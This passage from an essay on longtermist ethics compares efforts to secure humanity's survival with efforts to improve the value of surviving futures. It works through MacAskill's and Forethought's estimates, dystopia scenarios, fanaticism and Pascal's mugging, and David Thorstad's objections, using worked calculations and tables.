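The gain of 0.72 is 36 times the gain of 0.02. Raising the value of surviving futures from 10 to 12.5 percent would add as much as eliminating every risk to survival, because 0.8 × 0.125 is also 0.10. Each kind of work also makes the other more valuable, so solving both problems adds 0.92, which is 0.18 more than the separate gains combined.

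The 36 is the product of two ratios. Survival is 4 times as likely as failure (80/20), and surviving futures miss 9 times as much value as they achieve (90/10). Being more pessimistic about survival doesn't overturn the conclusion. If we treat Christiano's 46 percent chance of irreversible damage as the chance of not surviving, the ratio is still about 11 (54/46 × 9). The value of F matters more, and Forethought's ratios range from only 1.9 when S is 65 percent and F is 50 percent to 9,801 when S is 99 percent and F is 1 percent.

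Nobody can solve either problem completely, so the factor of 36 is a poor guide to what a particular project could achieve. With MacAskill's numbers, adding one percentage point to F is worth 8 times as much as adding one to S. Forethought also guesses that the quality of surviving futures is a problem about 100 times larger in scale than survival, 10 to 100 times more neglected, and 10 to 100 times harder to make progress on. Taken literally, these guesses imply that work on better futures is 10 to 1,000 times as valuable as work on survival. MacAskill is confident only that the two are roughly comparable in value, so he evidently doesn't put much trust in this calculation.

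### Whether the best futures are a narrow target

F can be as low as 10 percent only if most futures that look good fall far short of the best. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) test this idea on a "common-sense utopia", where a hundred billion people at a time live free and very happy lives, war has ended, nature has recovered and animals hardly suffer. They argue that even this world might achieve only a small fraction of the value possible.

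One reason is that a single moral mistake can ruin a lot of value without anyone noticing. Since farming began, most people have lived in societies with practices such as slavery or the subjugation of women, and often neither the powerful nor the victims saw these as wrong. A future society might own conscious digital minds as if they were ordinary software, and these minds might greatly outnumber people.

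Moorhouse and MacAskill model this by treating the value of a future as the product of several independent factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, each equally likely to score anything between 0 and 1. With five factors, a future that scores 0.9 on four of them and 0.1 on the other has an average score of 0.74 but a value of 0.07. The expected value of the future is 0.03, while a future better than 99.9 percent of the others has a value of about 0.48. Only about 1.5 percent of futures reach half that value.

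This result depends heavily on the assumption that the factors are independent. A society that thinks carefully about animals will probably think carefully about digital minds too. If all five factors always had the same score, the expected value would be 0.17 instead of 0.03. If the value of a future were the average of its factors rather than their product, the expected value would be 0.5. The model illustrates what a narrow target would look like, but it isn't evidence that there is one.

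Their other reason is scale. On some moral views, twice the resources can produce twice the value, without limit. Humanity could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies, so on these views a perfect civilisation that stayed in the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value.

Many people will reject a scale on which a wonderful world scores close to zero. The low scores come from how Moorhouse and MacAskill define value. A future is worth 0.1 if it is as good as a 10 percent chance of the best feasible future and a 90 percent chance of extinction. Someone who wouldn't swap common-sense utopia for a 60 percent chance of the best future and a 40 percent chance of extinction must value it at 0.6 or more. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their view isn't intuitively obvious once value is defined this way. They defend it mainly by arguing that more easygoing moral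 views have serious problems of their own.

People could also live well in a future that scores low. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, from April 2026, includes a comment that the joy and freedom in such a world would be entirely real, however small a share of the possible value it achieved. This matters for dystopia because the same future can seem benign to the people living in it, who would judge it by their own lives, and near-worthless to MacAskill, who compares it with what humanity might have had.

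### Whether people would aim at the target

Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but aeroplanes are common because engineers aim to build them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) asks whether future people would similarly aim for the best futures, and argues that most probably would not. People agree about the value of health and wealth partly because these help with almost any goal. Once everyone has plenty of both, people may disagree much more about what to do with them. AI advisers could correct factual mistakes, but people may choose advisers who share their values, as politicians do now.

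Forethought is more hopeful about trade. If most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority wants as many happy beings as possible, the majority could keep the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to the minority. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted.

Bargaining also makes threats possible. A group that doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat vast numbers of them unless people who do care hand over resources. If groups carried out even a few such threats, the suffering might outweigh much of the good elsewhere. Trade works only for people who have something to trade, so a small ruling group is a serious obstacle. Forethought found that a surprising number of readers expected that, under the right conditions, even a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what is best and doing it. That seems much too optimistic, since a dictator could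 refuse to reconsider.

MacAskill changed his estimate of F because of these arguments. In his earlier book *What We Owe the Future*, he put it below 1 percent. He later raised it to around 10 percent, then lowered it slightly to between 5 and 10 percent. If S stays at 80 percent, an F of 1 percent gives a ratio of 396, 5 percent gives 76, and 10 percent gives 36. MacAskill's change of mind over a few years therefore changed the ratio by a factor of five to ten.

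Forethought considers tractability the weakest part of the case. A single foundation can pay for stockpiles of protective equipment against a pandemic, but rules about the rights of digital minds or the ownership of other star systems require governments to agree. Some of these questions may arise only after AI has transformed the world, and today's work could be irrelevant by then. Forethought replies that work on AI takeover also looked hopeless a decade ago and became practical after researchers laid the foundations. This is encouraging, but a fair test would also count the fields that looked hopeless and never became practical.

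MacAskill agrees that it might be reckless to aim for an ideal that nobody can yet describe. He proposes aiming instead for "viatopia", a state in which existential risk is very low, many moral views can flourish, and society makes major decisions thoughtfully and keeps many futures open. Achieving viatopia would include preventing a permanent dictatorship, whatever the best future turns out to be.

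### Futures worse than extinction

Forethought's formula assumes that F is positive, meaning that survival is good on average. MacAskill says that the risk of astronomical suffering might be the top priority on some values, but the series mostly leaves such futures aside. The formula also handles dystopia awkwardly, because it counts a future within 0.001 of zero as a failure to survive, but counts one full of misery, worth perhaps −0.5, as survival that lowers F. Listing the outcomes separately is clearer, as in this invented example, where *v* is the value of a dystopia.

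| Outcome | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 10% | 0 |
| Dystopia | 5% | *v* |
| Mediocre future | 65% | 0.1 |
| Near-best future | 20% | 1 |

The expected value is

0.10 × 0 + 0.05*v* + 0.65 × 0.1 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.265 + 0.05*v*

Suppose a government can halve either the risk of dystopia or the risk of extinction. Halving the risk of dystopia takes 2.5 percentage points from dystopia and, we assume, gives them to the mediocre future. The gain is

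0.025 × (0.1 − *v*) = 0.0025 − 0.025*v*

Halving the risk of extinction frees 5 points. If these spread over the surviving futures in proportion to their present probabilities, each point is worth the average value of a surviving future, which is (0.265 + 0.05*v*) / 0.9. The gain is

0.05 × (0.265 + 0.05*v*) / 0.9 ≈ 0.0147 + 0.0028*v*

The gains are equal when 0.0025 − 0.025*v* = 0.0147 + 0.0028*v*, which gives *v* ≈ −0.44.

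| Value of dystopia | Gain from halving the risk of dystopia | Gain from halving the risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0147 |
| −0.44 | 0.0135 | 0.0135 |
| −1 | 0.0275 | 0.0119 |
| −5.3 | 0.1350 | 0 |

If dystopia is merely worthless, halving the risk of extinction is about six times as valuable as halving the risk of dystopia. If dystopia is as bad as the near-best future is good, halving the risk of dystopia is more than twice as valuable as halving the risk of extinction, even though dystopia is only half as likely. To judge whether a particular dystopia is as bad as −0.44, someone can imagine choosing between extinction and a gamble that leads to either that dystopia or the near-best future. At −0.44, the gamble is worth taking only if the chance of the near-best future is at least 31 percent (0.44/1.44).

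The threshold is sensitive to how probability taken from extinction or dystopia is redistributed among the other futures. In the calculation, a world saved from extinction has a 22 percent chance of becoming near-best, but a world saved from dystopia has no chance. If the probability taken from dystopia is also divided proportionally between the mediocre and near-best futures, the threshold rises to −0.25.

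Worlds that narrowly avoid extinction may also be worse than average. Forethought imagines a well-run world with a 2 percent risk of catastrophe and an F of 19 percent, and a badly run world with a 38 percent risk and an F of 1 percent. If each is equally likely, F averages 10 percent. But 95 percent of catastrophes happen in the badly run world, so a future rescued from catastrophe has an expected value of only 1.9 percent. In the example with four outcomes, if every world saved from extinction became mediocre, preventing dystopia would be better whenever *v* was below −0.1.

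If *v* is below −5.3, the expected value of the whole future is negative, and preventing extinction makes things worse on average. Giving extra weight to the worst outcomes can make this threshold much higher. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, argues that people may weigh outcomes this way, and that decision rules which allow it sometimes favour an earlier extinction.

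A simple rule of this kind starts from the worst outcome and multiplies each improvement on it by the square of the chance of doing at least that well. In the example, there is a 95 percent chance of avoiding dystopia, an 85 percent chance of getting at least a mediocre future, and a 20 percent chance of a near-best one. If dystopia is the worst outcome, the value of the future is

*v* + 0.95² × (0 − *v*) + 0.85² × 0.1 + 0.20² × 0.9

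which is negative once *v* is below about −1.1. Few people would accept that a 5 percent risk of dystopia makes extinction preferable, and this may be a reason to reject such strong caution. It also shows that "playing safe" doesn't always mean protecting humanity's survival.

### Who decides how bad a contented dystopia is

Everyone would give a negative value to a world of permanent torture. A contented society like the one in Huxley's *Brave New World* is much harder to rate, because its value depends on whether a good life needs more than pleasant experiences or satisfied wants.

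A hedonist, who counts only experiences, might rate it above the mediocre future. By that standard, its rulers could improve it further by replacing the citizens with what Moorhouse and MacAskill call "happiness machines", blissful beings without meaningful autonomy or growth. Someone who values satisfying people's desires could count only the desires people would keep after learning how those desires arose, which would lower the score, perhaps by a lot. Someone who thinks liberty is essential might consider a permanently managed humanity worse than no humanity at all. The table uses invented values for the three judgements.

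| View of the managed society | *v* | Gain from halving the risk of dystopia | Gain from halving the risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonist | +0.3 | −0.0050 | 0.0156 |
| Desire-based | +0.1 | 0 | 0.0150 |
| Liberty-based | −0.6 | 0.0175 | 0.0131 |

On the hedonist's figures, halving the risk of this society does harm, because it moves people from contentment to mediocrity. Preventing it is the better choice only on the liberty-based view. But even someone who cares a great deal about liberty needs a further argument to give the society a negative value, because a life without freedom can be much worse than it should be and still be better than no life.

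People who are unsure which view is right could average them. If they give each view equal credence, *v* is about −0.07, so halving the risk of extinction is the better option by a wide margin. But averaging puts all three views on the same scale, and there is no obvious way to compare a hedonist's unit of value with a libertarian's.

Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example in which the choice between two plans depends on how moral views are put on a common scale. Under all three views they consider, extinction has a value of 0 and the best feasible future has a value of 1. The worst feasible future has a value of −1 under two of the views and −10,000 under the third. A cautious plan has a 90 percent chance of common-sense utopia, a 5 percent chance of the best future and a 5 percent chance of extinction. A bold plan has a 70 percent chance of the best future, a 20 percent chance of extinction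 and a 10 percent chance of dystopia. If the dystopia is the worst feasible future, a simple average of the three views gives the cautious plan a value of about +0.5 and the bold plan about −333. Under another way of scaling the views, the bold plan looks far better than the cautious one.

### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

In that average, one view with a credence of a third determines the result because the stakes are so large under it. A very unlikely outcome can have the same effect. If a vast dystopia would be worth −10,000, a 0.003 percent chance of it would outweigh all the good in the example with four outcomes.

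Philosophers call a decision rule fanatical if it lets tiny probabilities of enormous stakes override near-certain benefits of ordinary size. Their standard illustration is Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks a man for his wallet and promises to use magic powers to repay him with 10²⁰ happy days. The man thinks there is a 1 in 10¹⁵ chance that the stranger will deliver. The expected return is still 100,000 happy days, so a person who maximises expected value should hand over the wallet. If the man becomes more sceptical, the stranger can keep the expected return just as high by promising more days.

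The same reasoning can favour gambling with civilisation. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a guaranteed common-sense utopia with a gamble that offers a 0.001 percent chance of a near-best future and otherwise ends in extinction. If value grows in proportion to resources, the gamble is far better, because common-sense utopia uses only one solar system. On the same assumption, the gamble would be worth about 200,000 times as much as even a perfect civilisation that filled the Milky Way.

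People can avoid these conclusions by ignoring very small probabilities. The philosopher Bradley Monton defends a rule of this kind, which lets the man keep his wallet. But whether the rule ignores a risk depends on how finely people divide the possibilities. Suppose someone ignores any possibility with a chance of one in a million or less. A 1 percent chance of dystopia is above that limit, but if an analyst divides it into 20,000 equally likely scenarios, each has a chance of one in 2 million, and the person ignores the whole risk. The rule also gives bad results when a million people each ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone.

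Another response is to put an upper limit on value, so that no promise can be big enough to dominate. Moorhouse and MacAskill explain that the difficulty is how to treat bad outcomes. If there is no limit to how bad an outcome can be, a small chance of a vast dystopia still outweighs everything else, and a view like this may favour extinction. If there is a limit, then once a world is near it, adding any amount of suffering hardly matters, and a small benefit could justify it.

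The implications also depend on whether good and bad things count towards one limit or two. With separate limits, a civilisation spread across the universe might contain an enormous number of happy star systems for each miserable one and still lose more than half its possible value. With a single limit on the difference between good and bad, a million galaxies of happiness and a million of misery cancel out, and adding one happy solar system can turn a worthless universe into a mostly great one. Neither result seems right, although both are easier to accept than paying the mugger.

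Some people accept fanaticism. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that there is some chance of creating infinitely many happy minds, which makes the expected value of survival infinite. One commenter replied that every action would then have infinite expected value, since each leaves some such chance open. Infinite expected value therefore doesn't help us choose between actions. There may also be a chance of infinite misery, in which case the expected value would be infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. In *The unexpected value of the future*, Wilkinson tries to repair expected value theory to handle difficult distributions of future value, but also offers an argument for risk aversion.

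None of this is a reason to dismiss dystopia as a Pascalian worry. Caplan estimates the probability of lasting tyranny at 5 percent and 80,000 Hours at 0.3 percent, and people buy insurance against risks that likely. The mugging problem arises when someone multiplies such a probability by trillions of future lives and by a one-in-a-billion chance that a particular donation will change the outcome.

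### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks many calculations of this kind greatly exaggerate the value of preventing extinction, even if we accept expected value and care about all future people equally. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), he starts with a simple model in which every century is equally valuable and has the same risk of extinction, *r*. If humanity survives this century, it can expect to last 1/*r* centuries, counting this one.

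If the risk is 20 percent per century, survival is worth 5 centuries. Halving this century's risk adds 10 percentage points to the chance of survival, which is worth 0.1 × 5, or half a century. If the risk is 2 percent, survival is worth 50 centuries, but halving the risk adds only 1 point, which is again worth half a century. In general, reducing this century's risk by a given fraction is worth that fraction of a century, whatever the risk is. In this model, a higher risk therefore doesn't make prevention more important, though people who think the danger is high usually believe it does. Cutting a higher risk by the same fraction adds more to the chance of survival, but the higher risk also shortens the future that prevention would save, and the two effects cancel out.

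Prevention can still be enormously valuable if humanity is going through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a time of perils, after which the risk becomes very low. The table shows Thorstad's results for reducing this century's risk by a tenth, measured in centuries of present value. He assumes a risk of 20 percent per century until that period ends.

| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
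|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far and so soon. If new technology makes this century dangerous, later technology may be even more dangerous. Some writers hope that humanity will become wiser, but he finds that their accounts lack detail. He also examines an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which richer societies spend more on safety until the risk almost vanishes. In that model the danger comes from consumption, whereas most people who worry about extinction worry about technology such as AI and engineered viruses.

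*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) applies similar reasoning to published estimates. Bostrom calculated that if 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth over the next billion years, reducing the risk of existential catastrophe by one millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives. Thorstad replies that for humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years, the risk per century must fall to around two in a million, so the seemingly tiny improvement is actually huge.

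Thorstad also criticises a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie for a $250 billion programme that would reduce the risk of extinction from biological disasters by 1 percent of its present level. One of their models put the cost at $18 to $50 per year of life saved, but they ignored other dangers that might kill the people the programme saved. If the total extinction risk is 20 percent per century, Thorstad calculates that each year of life saved would cost $7,100 to $20,000. If the programme also reduces the risk only in this century, the cost rises to $35,000 to $100,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities. Thorstad adds that fertility tends to fall as countries become richer, so future populations may be much smaller than resources allow.

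The philosopher Richard Chappell answers that a time of perils doesn't have to be likely. In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (2025), he argues that a 1 percent credence in a model with enormous stakes is enough to make the expected stakes high, whatever the other 99 percent implies. Thorstad's own table supports him, since a one-tenth reduction is worth 0.1 centuries in the simple model and 160 centuries in another. Someone with 99 percent credence in the first model and 1 percent in the second should value the reduction at about 1.7 centuries (0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 160), which is 17 times its value in the simple model.

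Thorstad calls this the "nontrivial probability gambit" in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, on the blog Reflective Altruism. He objects that people who make such arguments assign a probability to an implausible claim without offering much new evidence for it. Chappell is right that showing that a hypothesis is unproven doesn't show that its probability is negligible. But Thorstad also has a point, because 1 percent isn't a neutral starting point, especially when the conclusion is nearly proportional to it. Chappell dismisses Pascal's muggers by giving their claims an extremely low probability, so he accepts that some high-stakes claims deserve much less than 1 percent.

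A commenter on Chappell's essay persuaded himself that expecting a very long future doesn't require implausible confidence, though he had set out to show that it does. A modest assumption is that after humanity has survived N centuries, its chance of extinction in the next is about 1 in N. Its chance of reaching century N is then also about 1 in N, so the expected number of centuries is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, a sum that grows without limit.

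The sum grows extremely slowly, though, reaching only about 17 after 10 million centuries, or a billion years. For the future to be astronomically valuable within that time, later centuries would have to be worth far more than this one. If each century's value increased in proportion to its number, the total would be 10 million times the value of the present century. The argument therefore depends more on growth, such as settling other star systems or creating digital minds, than on survival alone.

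In the discussion that Mathers (2025) began with *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, Ryan Greenblatt argued that very large future populations are not vanishingly unlikely, since some people already want to create vast numbers of digital minds and no group clearly opposes it. He also expected low fertility to end eventually, since people who want large families have more descendants. Another participant, Trammell, argued that Thorstad's objections don't defeat the case for asteroid monitoring, which is a cheap way to protect the future. Critics replied that this is a special case because astronomers can predict where asteroids will go. The path to a permanent dictatorship is much harder to predict.

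*Contra Thorstad* makes the bolder reply that Thorstad's corrections are too small to matter. Even if they reduce the value of preventing extinction a hundredfold, that value is still enormous, because the future might contain 10⁵² happy people. This reply works only for someone willing to let small chances of such numbers decide what to do, a view known as fanaticism that many people find hard to accept.

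Thorstad's models treat every catastrophe as extinction, so they don't measure the value of preventing a dystopia. They also don't change MacAskill's figure of 36, because a shorter future reduces the benefits of surviving and flourishing by the same factor. That weakens the case for working on either one rather than helping people alive today, but it doesn't change how the two compare.

Dystopia may be an exception because it could last longer than a free society. The strict control that could end the time of perils could also make a tyranny permanent. If free societies face a 20 percent risk of extinction per century, they would last 5 centuries on average. A world government that suppressed every dangerous technology might reduce the risk to 1 percent and last 100 centuries on average. Its total harm would then equal the total good of a free future if each century under it were only a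 twentieth as bad as a free century is good.
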